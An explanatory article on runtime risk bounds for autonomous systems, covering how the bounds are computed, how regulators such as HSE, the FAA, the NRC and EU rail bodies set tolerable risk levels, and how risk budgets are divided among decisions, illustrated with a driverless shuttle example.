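# Runtime risk bounds for autonomous systems: how they are computed, used and justified

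## What a runtime risk bound is

A runtime risk bound is an upper limit on the probability of a specified harm. An autonomous system computes it during operation from the information it has at that moment. If the bound exceeds the risk that someone has agreed to tolerate, the system refuses the action, slows down, or hands control to a simpler system. The vocabulary and tolerated rates come from safety engineering, and most methods for computing the bound come from statistics and control theory. Systems in satellite navigation, spacecraft operations and nuclear power already compute risk during operation. Driverless vehicles and robots that rely on machine learning are newer candidates.

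For example, a regulator might accept one serious crossing collision per million hours of service from a driverless shuttle that makes 20 road crossings an hour. The shuttle makes 20 million crossings in a million hours, so the accepted risk of a serious collision is 1 in 20 million per crossing, or 5 in 100 million.

### Hazard, harm and risk

*Harm* is physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, according to the entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, according to the *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a washing machine. The rotating drum is a hazard, someone opening the door while it turns is the hazardous event, and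 the consequences range from water on the floor to crushed fingers. The shuttle's hazard is a heavy vehicle moving across other traffic.

The word *risk* has several definitions. Electropedia (2013) defines it as a combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the language of system safety, draws on a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre and defines risk as the expected value of harm. In work on autonomous systems, the word often has a narrower meaning. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that researchers commonly quantify risk as the probability of a harmful event. Runtime risk bounds follow this usage. An engineer specifies one harm, including its severity, and the system bounds the probability of that harm.

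A single bound on "serious crossing collision" does not distinguish a broken leg from five deaths. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a framework for assessing risk in operation, instead sorts events into severity classes and gives each class its own maximum rate.

### Per crossing, per hour, per day

A probability of harm means little without its unit. *Definitions and Terminology* puts the chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 per year and, citing an old study of one group of airlines, the chance of dying on a commercial flight at about 1 in 4.5 million per flight. The second figure is about 300 times smaller, so somebody who took 300 flights a year would run about the same yearly risk from flying as from the roads.

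Safety engineers choose the unit by how often a safety function is needed. Lundteigen gives the convention as a probability of failure *per demand* for a function that faces less than one demand a year on average, and a rate of dangerous failures *per hour* for one in frequent or continuous use. Multiplying the probability per demand by the demand rate gives the failure rate. A protective function that fails on 5 demands in 1,000 and faces one demand a year lets through one hazardous event every 200 years on average.

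A third unit, *per mission*, covers a whole flight, shift or journey. If the shuttle's mission is a ten-hour day with 200 crossings, its allowance of 5 in 100 million per crossing adds up to 1 in 100,000 per day. Adding up the crossings can overstate the day's risk but never understates it, whether or not the crossings are independent. The allowance per crossing depends on the number of crossings per hour. If the operator moved the shuttle to a route with 60 crossings an hour and the regulator kept the hourly figure, each crossing would get a third of the old allowance.

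### Estimates, bounds and confidence

Suppose the shuttle has made 10,000 crossings without a collision. Its true collision probability could still be above zero, and an upper bound states how high it could be before such a record became surprising. If each crossing independently had a 3 in 10,000 chance of a collision, the shuttle would still complete 10,000 crossings without one about one time in twenty. So 3 in 10,000 is an upper bound at 95% confidence. That is 6,000 times the probability the regulator accepts, so a record of this length is far too short to show that the shuttle meets the regulator's limit.

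The 3 in 10,000 in that bound is the upper limit on the risk. The 95% is the *confidence level* of the procedure, not the probability of a safe crossing. If many identical shuttles each gathered their own record and computed a bound the same way, at least 95% of those bounds would lie at or above the true risk.

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) distinguishes the tolerated share of failures, ε, from the tolerated chance that the guarantee itself fails, β. Its experiment simulates adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Each trial draws a fresh set of calibration data and uses it throughout. Among the stretches of driving that begin safe in each trial, the experimenters calculate the share that stay safe for a fixed number of steps. They then check whether that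 share reaches 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − β of the trials.

The confidence level needs as much attention as the bound. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under risk regulation, discusses a failure bound of one in a billion at 99% confidence. That leaves up to a 1% chance that the bound is wrong because the data were unrepresentative, in which case the true failure probability could be almost anything. Averaged over the randomness in both the data and a single use, the failure probability is only guaranteed to be at most 1% plus one in a billion, and the first term is ten million times the second. Repeated use doesn't average out this error, because a system calibrated on unrepresentative data carries it into every decision until somebody recalibrates the system.

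A risk bound that is more likely to hold is generally looser. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note this trade-off in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which derives bounds on the harm an AI system's actions might cause.

### Marginal and conditional guarantees

A risk bound can be correct on average but too low for the situation a system is currently in. A *marginal guarantee* holds on average over the situations the system meets, while a *conditional guarantee* holds given its particular situation or history.

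Suppose fog covers the road at 1 crossing in 100, and the shuttle's collision probability averaged over all crossings is exactly the accepted 5 in 100 million. If the clear crossings carry almost no risk, the foggy ones can carry 5 in a million each. The bound is then correct on average but too low by a factor of 100 at every foggy crossing, so it understates the risk to a passenger who travels only on foggy mornings.

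*SAGE-CP* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) calculates how much weaker a guarantee over all cases can be within a single group. If success is guaranteed in a share 1 − α of all cases, the guaranteed success rate in a group that makes up a share π of them is only 1 − α/π, or zero once π is α or less. With a 90% guarantee, the success rate can be as low as 60% in a group that makes up a quarter of the cases, and zero in a group that makes up a tenth.

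They also measured the gap in image classifiers that use one model for easy images and additional models for hard ones. The classifiers return a set of possible labels and succeed when the set contains the true label. Across ten benchmarks, the overall success rate averaged 0.900, matching the target, but the rate on the worse of the two routes averaged 0.623. Calibrating each route separately raised that to 0.887 but made the label sets somewhat larger.

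The gap is sometimes smaller. Kim and Kim (2026), in *KEPT*, used recordings from a ground robot in indoor smoke to set a safety margin around mapped walls, aiming to cover 90% of the truly unsafe spots. A single margin for all conditions covered 87.3% in the foggiest quarter of the data and 91.3% in the clearest quarter. The uncertainty interval for the foggiest quarter includes 90%, so the shortfall there could be due to chance. But the average alone doesn't show whether the gap is small, as it is here, or large.

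Conditional guarantees are not required everywhere, mostly because they need far more data, and sometimes because they cannot be achieved. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on one family of statistical methods, gives procedures for guarantees within large groups of cases and proves that some finer guarantees are impossible without further assumptions.

Practical schemes distinguish only a manageable number of situations. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) object to giving a machine-learning component a single failure probability, since a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear conditions. They divide the *operational domain*, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each make eight situations, and each needs its own evidence.

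### Why a figure fixed before deployment falls short

A risk averaged over conditions depends on how often each condition occurs. If fog affects 1 crossing in 100 over the year but 1 in 10 in November, the shuttle's average risk in November is about ten times its yearly average, even though the shuttle hasn't changed. A figure calculated in the summer would not reflect this increase.

Design-time guarantees also rest on assumptions that can fail later. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues discuss an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the sea floor. Formal verification had shown that the vehicle would not lose the pipeline or hit an obstacle if it responded to its controls as modelled and its sonar errors stayed within limits. Murky water or a strong current could break those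 conditions. Ruchkin and colleagues propose computing, during the mission, the probability that the assumptions still hold. If the list of assumptions is complete, that probability is a lower bound on the chance of a safe mission, and subtracting it from one gives a runtime risk bound. The bound may be very loose, because a broken assumption does not always lead to an accident. To meet the shuttle's allowance this way, a monitor would have to compute a probability of at least 99.999995% that the assumptions hold.

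Testing in advance cannot cover every context a capable system might meet, as Bengio and colleagues argue. Evaluating risk during operation narrows the problem to the current context. It can also avoid needless caution. A shuttle that always followed a rule strict enough for fog, for example, would drive more slowly than necessary in clear weather.

This does not require the system to relearn anything while running. Kim and Kim fix a margin for each class of sensing conditions beforehand, and the robot picks the margin that matches what its sensor returns. Other schemes compute more at runtime. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, feed measured fog, rain and lighting into a probabilistic model of an automated parking system, which returns an expected level of performance and a variance. Hartsell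 and colleagues update the rates of hazardous events from component faults, weather and monitor readings. Their calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average, excluding the monitors, and its output correlated strongly with collisions across 600 runs in a driving simulator. The correlation is good evidence that the method can distinguish riskier situations from safer ones, but it does not make the output an upper limit. The output is an estimate in the sense used above, as is that of the parking model.

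### Observe, compute, compare, act

At the kerb, the shuttle would go through four steps:

1. It observes the visibility, the approaching traffic and the state of its own sensors.
2. It computes an upper limit on the probability of a serious collision if it crosses now.
3. It compares that limit with 5 in 100 million.
4. It crosses if the limit is low enough, and otherwise waits and starts again, or calls a remote operator.

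Waiting is the shuttle's *fallback*, the simpler, trusted action it switches to when the bound is too high. Stopping is no longer safe once the shuttle is halfway across the road, so before it sets off it has to establish that it can finish the crossing or get back.

*Run time assurance*, a method in control engineering, closely resembles this loop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a safety filter between the primary controller and the machine it steers. The filter monitors the machine's state and, when necessary, switches to a backup controller or adjusts the command to meet safety constraints. Designers can build the filter separately from the controller, so they can design the controller for performance. A runtime risk bound gives the filter a probability on which to base its interventions.

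The second step can draw on four kinds of source. Trials give a bound based on the number of failures in a known number of attempts. Calibration data, which pair past predictions with actual outcomes, give a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of the prediction errors. A model of the system's dynamics gives an upper limit on the chance that disturbances will move the system from its current state into an unsafe one. A weighted set of competing models gives a bound equal to the harm prediction of a cautious model that is still plausible given the data.

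The loop creates its own difficulty because the system chooses its actions using the same readings that the bound relies on. Kim and Kim acknowledge that their guarantee covers a new location drawn from the same population as the calibration data, whereas the planner picks its path from the perceived map, including its errors. Similarly, the shuttle sets off when its sensors show an empty road, including every time they have missed a car. Recomputing the bound several times a second while the shuttle waits also makes it more likely that a falsely low value will appear at some point.

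### The safety case

A computed bound needs a separate justification, which in many industries goes into a *safety case*. The practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote the UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. BSI, the British standards body, uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe" in the definition in its 2023 vocabulary for automated vehicles. The shuttle's bound would be one piece of evidence in such an argument, which would also have to justify the data behind the bound and the figure of one collision per million hours that the regulator accepted.

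## Which small risks safety engineering has accepted

The shuttle's limit of one serious collision per million hours is invented. Regulators of factories, aircraft, reactors, rockets and trains have had to set real limits, and several have published their reasoning. Some started from risks that people already ran, and others from the cost of reducing a risk. The best-known figure in aviation also depends on dividing by an assumed hundred cases, because nobody could count the real number.

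### Tolerable risk in Great Britain

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain, sorts risks into three regions. It treats risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It calls risks in the bottom region broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for more to be done about them. People accept risks in the middle region, called tolerable, for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, on the understanding that somebody has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically.

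HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives numerical boundaries for the risk of death. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable.

According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE set the worker's limit at 1 in 1,000 because that approximated the risk that high-risk groups already ran in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower as a matter of judgement. It defends 1 in a million by comparing it with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. An added risk of 1 in a million raises that by 0.01%.

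HSE remarks that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work, so even the higher rate was about one-thirteenth of the limit. HSE set the limits with the hardest-to-control activities in mind, and most industries do much better.

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish scattered deaths from a disaster. If a plant exposes each of 100,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in a million per year, it might kill either one person every ten years or a thousand people at once every 10,000 years. For major industrial sites, HSE therefore also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. This criterion goes back to the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to the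 surrounding population, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires more than staying under the limit. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, whoever creates a risk must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE describes this as setting a goal without prescribing how to reach it. Specialists call the resulting level of risk ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

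HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a risk weighs it against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The test is weighted towards safety, so the law can require a measure even when its cost exceeds its benefit.

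Most cases need no arithmetic because HSE expects companies to follow recognised good practice, but a new technology may not have any. The shuttle's operator would then have to ask what more it could do and why it had not done it, perhaps using a formal cost-benefit analysis.

HSE has no formula for how gross the disproportion must be, which leaves a lot to judgement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 on the ratio of cost to benefit, but said it was unclear how the ratio should rise with risk. Suppose a better radar would prevent one death over the life of the shuttle fleet. The operator would have to fit it at any price up to £1.65 million with a ratio of 1, or up to £16.5 million with a ratio of 10.

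The duty also affects what a system should do while it runs. If the shuttle's bound is just under the limit but waiting two more seconds would halve the bound, the shuttle should wait, because the delay is negligible. If it only compared the bound with the limit, it would cross without waiting.

### One in a billion per flight hour

*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets the allowable probability of a failure according to its severity. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" condition, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft.

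The last figure dates from the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s and the British airworthiness requirements that followed. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, and reasoned that a new design should do no worse than that share, or 1 in 10 million per hour. Adding up the probability of every hazard on an aircraft turned out to be impractical. So the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

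10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

An older European guidance text, *AMJ 25.1309*, says that the figure of 100 is assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, their total risk would be three times what the authority intended. The FAA also counts a calculated value up to three times higher as "on the order of" 1 in a billion. Dividing an accepted risk into equal shares is the simplest method, and satellite navigation uses a more careful one.

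The FAA doesn't accept a design on its calculated failure probability alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. A calculated probability of 1 in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The binding regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. The 1 in a billion figure appears only in the guidance, and manufacturers may propose another way to comply.

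The guidance also limits averaging. Risk is usually averaged over a typical flight, but some failures matter only in one phase, such as landing. For those, the FAA asks for the average risk under the conditions where the failure matters, so that hours of cruising don't dilute it. This is a small step from a marginal guarantee towards a conditional one.

### Safety goals for nuclear reactors

US regulators licensed reactors for two decades without such a number. They judged that a plant posed "no undue risk" but did not directly address "how safe is safe enough?", according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Until 1975, regulators had no method for calculating the risk of a reactor as a whole.

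After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted a trial set of goals. For each risk it proposed an upper limit that a plant must not exceed and a lower level to aim for. One benchmark was the estimated 10 to 200 people that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For a nuclear plant generating the same amount, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also proposed spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early death.

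The NRC's current goals also rest on comparison. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of that from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of that from all other causes. The international survey in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that analysts generally translate these limits into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death within about a mile of the site and 2 in a million for fatal cancer within ten miles. Those figures imply a yearly background risk of about 1 in 2,000 for a fatal accident and 1 in 500 for a fatal cancer.

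Deaths are hard to calculate because they depend on weather, evacuation and where people live, so engineers mostly work with two substitutes. These are a *core damage frequency* of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a frequency of large early releases of radioactive material of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A neighbour's risk is the frequency of the accident multiplied by the chance that the accident kills that neighbour. If large early releases happen at the substitute frequency, the goal for prompt deaths is met as long as a release kills a given person nearby in at most 1 case in 20. If core damage happens at its substitute frequency, the cancer goal is met as long as core damage leads to a fatal cancer in a given person in at most 1 case in 50. The substitutes are reliable only where these two limits hold, which may vary between sites and reactor designs.

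None of these figures is a limit in US law. NRC staff (1998) described core damage frequency as subsidiary to the health objectives, and the Commission later told the staff to state in its policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. NRC's draft guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2012) treats the substitutes as an example of a prudent margin above the protection the law requires.

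Limits vary between countries. Gordon and colleagues list a Dutch limit on core damage of 1 in a million per reactor-year, a hundred times stricter than the US objective. Swiss law sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants. For an accident that kills 100 people, the basic UK level is 1 in 100,000 per year. The Dutch formula allows 1 in 1,000 divided by the square of the number of deaths, or 1 in 10 million per year. The two are not quite comparable because the Dutch count leaves out later cancers, but a hundredfold difference is hard to explain by engineering alone.

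An optional US licensing route for nuclear reactors, called Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 keeps a fixed radiation dose standard for the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. For other events, applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings*.

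### Rocket launches and railways

US launch regulations (14 CFR Part 450) limit the *expected* number of casualties among the public, meaning deaths or serious injuries, to 1 in 10,000 per launch. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty reaches this limit, and so does a 1 in a million chance of a hundred casualties. The regulations also limit each person's risk of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million per launch, or 1 in 100,000 for people working at neighbouring launch sites.

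These limits apply to each launch, so they don't cap the yearly total. At 200 launches a year, each at the collective limit, the public would suffer one casualty every 50 years on average. Doubling the number of launches would double the average number of casualties. The shuttle's regulator avoided this problem for each vehicle by setting an hourly rate, though a larger fleet would still increase the total.

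The EU's railway rules, in Implementing Regulation 402/2013 as amended in 2015, let a company show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or calculating the risk. For calculations about technical equipment, the target is at most one failure per billion operating hours if the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths. It is one per 10 million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. A company that meets the relevant target does not have to reduce that risk further. The targets apply to individual functions, so they are not accident rates for a train or a railway.

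Rail engineers also contributed two general principles. The French *GAMAB* principle requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The German principle of *minimum endogenous mortality* starts from the age group least likely to die, older children, whose yearly risk of death is about 2 in 10,000. The usual calculation assumes that a person is exposed to as many as 20 technical systems and allows each a twentieth of that risk, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

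### Automated driving

Both rail principles have reached road vehicles through ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system works as built but misjudges its surroundings. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the standard's reasons for accepting a risk, together with ALARP and *positive risk balance*. A system has a positive risk balance if it prevents more harm than it causes.

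The standard's worked example is automatic emergency braking, which can brake for an obstacle that isn't there and cause a rear-end collision. The criterion is that such braking should be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. An engineer divides the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If cars covered 500 billion kilometres with 250,000 such collisions, the limit would be one false braking event every 2 million kilometres. To be cautious, the engineer takes a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, and may add a safety factor.

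Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is too strict in one respect, because many false alarms end without a collision, and too lenient in another, because its benchmark includes rear-end collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative criterion for the whole driving system of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The shuttle might not meet it. If one serious crossing collision in four killed somebody, the accepted rate of such collisions would allow 2.5 deaths per 10 million hours from crossings alone.

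The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. It sets no numerical limit on risk. The first aim is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to express as an accident rate, since accident statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, similarly requires that the system not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It uses models of a competent driver to help decide which collisions are preventable.

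The criteria differ in what they count as well as in size:

| Criterion | Unit | Value | Who bears the risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for workers | Deaths per person per year | 1 in 1,000 | Workers | Guideline; ALARP duty is law |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | Deaths per person per year | 1 in 10,000 | People near the activity | Guideline; ALARP duty is law |
| HSE, accident killing 50 or more | Accidents per site per year | 1 in 5,000 | People around a major site | Guideline |
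| FAA, catastrophic failure | Each failure condition, per flight hour | 1 in 1 billion | Mainly people on board | Guidance on a binding rule |
| NRC, prompt death | Deaths per person per year | 5 in 10 million | People within about a mile | Goal |
| NRC, core damage | Accidents per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 | People near the plant, indirectly | Objective |
| US launch rules, collective | Expected casualties per launch | 1 in 10,000 | The public | Binding |
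| EU rail rules, many deaths | Each function, per operating hour | 1 in 1 billion | Passengers and others | Target in a binding regulation |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Deaths per hour of operation | 1 in 10 million | Passengers and other road users | Indicative figure in a binding regulation |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | None | Careful and competent driver | Passengers and other road users | Standard for statutory principles |

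The two figures of 1 in a billion are the smallest in the table, but each applies to a single failure condition or function, so they can't be compared directly with the EU's figure for a whole vehicle.

### An absolute limit, a comparison, or a balance of costs

The argument for an absolute limit is that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, however much others gain from the activity. An absolute limit is also the easiest rule to apply at runtime, because the system only has to compare one number with its bound. HSE records the objection that regulators who rely on such limits tend to assume the worst case, so they overestimate risks and impose disproportionate costs.

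Comparing a new system's risk with that of the existing one is easier for the regulator, because nobody has to set a monetary value on a life or justify a number from first principles. A new system that does better than the old one also reduces harm, even if neither is very safe. But people may never have agreed to the old risk. They may have had no alternative, like many of the miners and fishermen whose risks were the basis for the 1 in 1,000 figure. The comparison also needs data on similar journeys in similar places. Otherwise, a shuttle on quiet streets would look good against a national average that includes motorways.

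Weighing cost against benefit directs money to where it prevents the most harm, and it gives a reason to keep improving a system that has already met its risk limit. Its weakness, as HSE notes, is that it sets no upper bound on risk. If a risk were expensive enough to reduce, the calculation would allow any amount of it.

HSE combines these methods by setting an absolute limit, applying a cost test below it and expecting good practice throughout. The same arrangement seems right for a runtime bound. The system can refuse any action whose risk exceeds an absolute limit, perhaps one derived from a comparison, and choose among the remaining actions by considering what would be lost by waiting or slowing down.

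### The dispute over numerical limits

Critics object that a number makes a political choice look like a technical result. The regulators' documents largely support this objection. The NRC's advisory committee regarded setting the criteria as a mainly social and political task, and HSE writes that its boundaries reflect "the value preferences of stakeholders". Once a figure is published, though, people tend to forget how it was chosen. HSE insists that its criteria are guidelines and not rigid benchmarks. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, observes that industry nevertheless uses them widely when judging calculated risks.

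An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose the shuttle fleet runs 40,000 hours a year in a town of 20,000 people, and one serious collision in four is fatal. The accepted rate then allows one death per century, or an average risk of 1 in 2 million per resident per year, half the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. If the collision rate stayed the same but the whole risk fell on 500 people who live along the route, each would face a risk of 1 in 50,000 per year, 20 times the broadly acceptable level.

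In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, averaged over the population of Great Britain, which is below HSE's broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, and acknowledged that such concerns take priority over the average risk.

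Defenders of numerical limits reply that refusing to write a number down does not remove the risk. Reactors licensed before 1975 could have accidents too, and the regulator accepted that risk without stating its size. HSE likewise says that some harm will still occur under ALARP, and that the only way to eliminate the risk from an activity is to stop it. Numbers can also be in use when the regulator sets none. Sweden's regulator sets no figure for core damage but requires plant operators to define and justify their own, which vary between operators.

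The reply is a convincing case for having a numerical limit, at least for a machine that has to compare its risk bound with something. A shuttle without a published limit would still have a threshold in its software, chosen by an engineer whom the public could not question. But the reply does not resolve the complaint about unequal burdens. To address that, the regulator needs to set a limit for the most exposed person as well as one for the fleet, and explain how it chose both.

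### Design targets and rates in service

The FAA states that the probabilities it sets as design targets "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They help engineers judge failures that statistics can describe, while design errors, maintenance mistakes and flawed assumptions need other safeguards. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them, and with the rules about single failures, have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular failure occurs less than once in a billion hours.

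Accidents and incidents that followed system failures have also exposed gaps in the rules, and the FAA responded with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the guidance. Some of these events involved latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur and become dangerous when something else breaks. The earlier rules had not prevented the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure combined with one other failure could be catastrophic.

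For very rare events, the record may be too short to check the target, as it was with the shuttle's 10,000 crossings. A hundred reactors that exactly met the US objective for core damage would have one such accident per century on average. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use, partly to check the risk they estimated at release. It also separates the *acceptance criterion*, the tolerable level of risk, from the *validation target*, the test result that would support a claim to have met it. The shuttle's regulator would have to make the same separation. A limit of one collision per million hours could apply to the risk the shuttle calculates before each crossing or to the fleet's actual collision rate over the years, and a shuttle with a faulty model of traffic could meet the first limit while failing the second.

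## Dividing the accepted risk among decisions: satellite navigation

A single division converted the shuttle's limit of one serious collision per million hours into a limit of 5 in 100 million per crossing. If several components can cause or prevent a collision, an engineer has to divide that figure again among them. Aircraft that land by satellite navigation depend on such a division, carried down to the individual satellite.

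### Credit for a backup

Suppose the shuttle has an emergency brake that fails once in 100 demands. A collision then requires a dangerous error by the main controller and a failure of the brake. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the controller may make a dangerous error at 5 crossings in a million:

5 × 10⁻⁶ × 1/100 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

The brake allows the controller's limit to be 100 times higher, but a common cause of failure can remove most of that benefit. Suppose low sun blinds the controller's camera and the brake's sensor together, and accounts for 1 in 10 of the controller's errors. The brake fails in all of those cases and in 1 in 100 of the others, or about 11% of the controller's errors overall. A controller at its limit of 5 in a million would then cause about 11 times the accepted number of collisions. Even if the sun accounted for only 1 in 100 errors,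 there would be about twice the accepted number. The engineer therefore needs to know how often the brake fails when the controller has already made an error, rather than the brake's average failure rate.

### The union bound and risk budgets

Adding up risks over a day relies on the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If each step of a journey meets its limit, and those limits add up to no more than the limit for the journey, the journey meets its limit too.

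The sum can be close to the true probability or far above it. If each of 100 steps has a 0.01% chance of failure, the sum is 1%. The true probability of at least one failure is 0.995% if the steps fail independently, but only 0.01% if they always fail together. A vehicle that is too close to a wall now was probably too close a tenth of a second ago, so adding up the risk at every instant counts the same collision many times. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) notes that the union bound can be severely conservative when planners use it this way. The bound is much less conservative for separate crossings several minutes apart.

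The simplest risk budget gives every step an equal share. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, point out that a vehicle then has the same allowance far from any obstacle as right beside one. It can't use the allowance in the open and may need more near the obstacle. In an example from *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the total allowance was 3%. The true failure probability was far below 3% with equal shares, and very close to 3% when an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the shares.

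*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner that chooses the route and the risk shares together. In the paper's example, a small personal aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The passengers accept a 1% chance of missing their timed goals, such as reaching a scenic area within 30 minutes, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner can use more of each allowance where the shorter route is worth the added risk.

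The shuttle could do the same with its daily allowance of 1 in 100,000. Suppose 20 of its 200 crossings are at a busy junction, and the other 180 are on quiet streets and need only 1 in 100 million each. The shuttle could then allow about 41 in 100 million at each busy crossing, eight times the equal share, without raising the daily total. It would spend less time waiting at the junction, but people who use the junction would bear more of the risk. A limit on the risk to the most exposed person would still have to cap their share.

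The shuttle could also track how much of the day's allowance remains by subtracting the bound for each crossing. This is valid only if the bounds are conditional guarantees, meaning that each one holds given everything that has happened so far that day. Each crossing also needs its own cap, because otherwise a shuttle that had taken little risk all day could use up its remaining allowance on one very risky crossing in the evening.

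### The risk ledger

Many newer controllers propose several actions, and a separate checker approves or rejects each one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that limiting the checker's error for each proposal doesn't limit the risk of the action finally taken. Suppose the checker wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until one is approved. If the checker's errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of approving an unsafe action within 10 proposals and a 92% chance within 50. Ordinary retrying is enough to cause this, even if the controller isn't designed to exploit the checker's errors.

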